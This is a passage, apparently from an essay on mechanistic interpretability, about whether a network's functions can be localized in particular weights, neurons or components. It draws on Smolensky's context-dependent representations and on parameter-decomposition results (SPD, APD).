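In very small networks, a proof could replace the search. For example, no edit to the weights of the two-weight unit can change the answer about cats alone. But this result depends on which edits are allowed. If researchers could add a neuron that is active only for the input (1, 1), they could change that answer separately.

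A function might also have no fixed location because its representation changes with context. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) discusses Smolensky's example of coffee, which a network may represent with patterns that vary by context and share no common core. If a short rule determines which pattern the network uses, researchers could still localize the function in a family of parts. If they need a new part for almost every context, the list is little better than a lookup table.

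Nobody has yet reported all of these results for a function in a large language model. One possible case in a small network is the output matrix, which SPD treated as a single component of rank 50 but APD divided into many. Shilov and colleagues found no small group of neurons responsible for a layer's contribution on most prompts, but those contributions might still be localized in directions or weight components.
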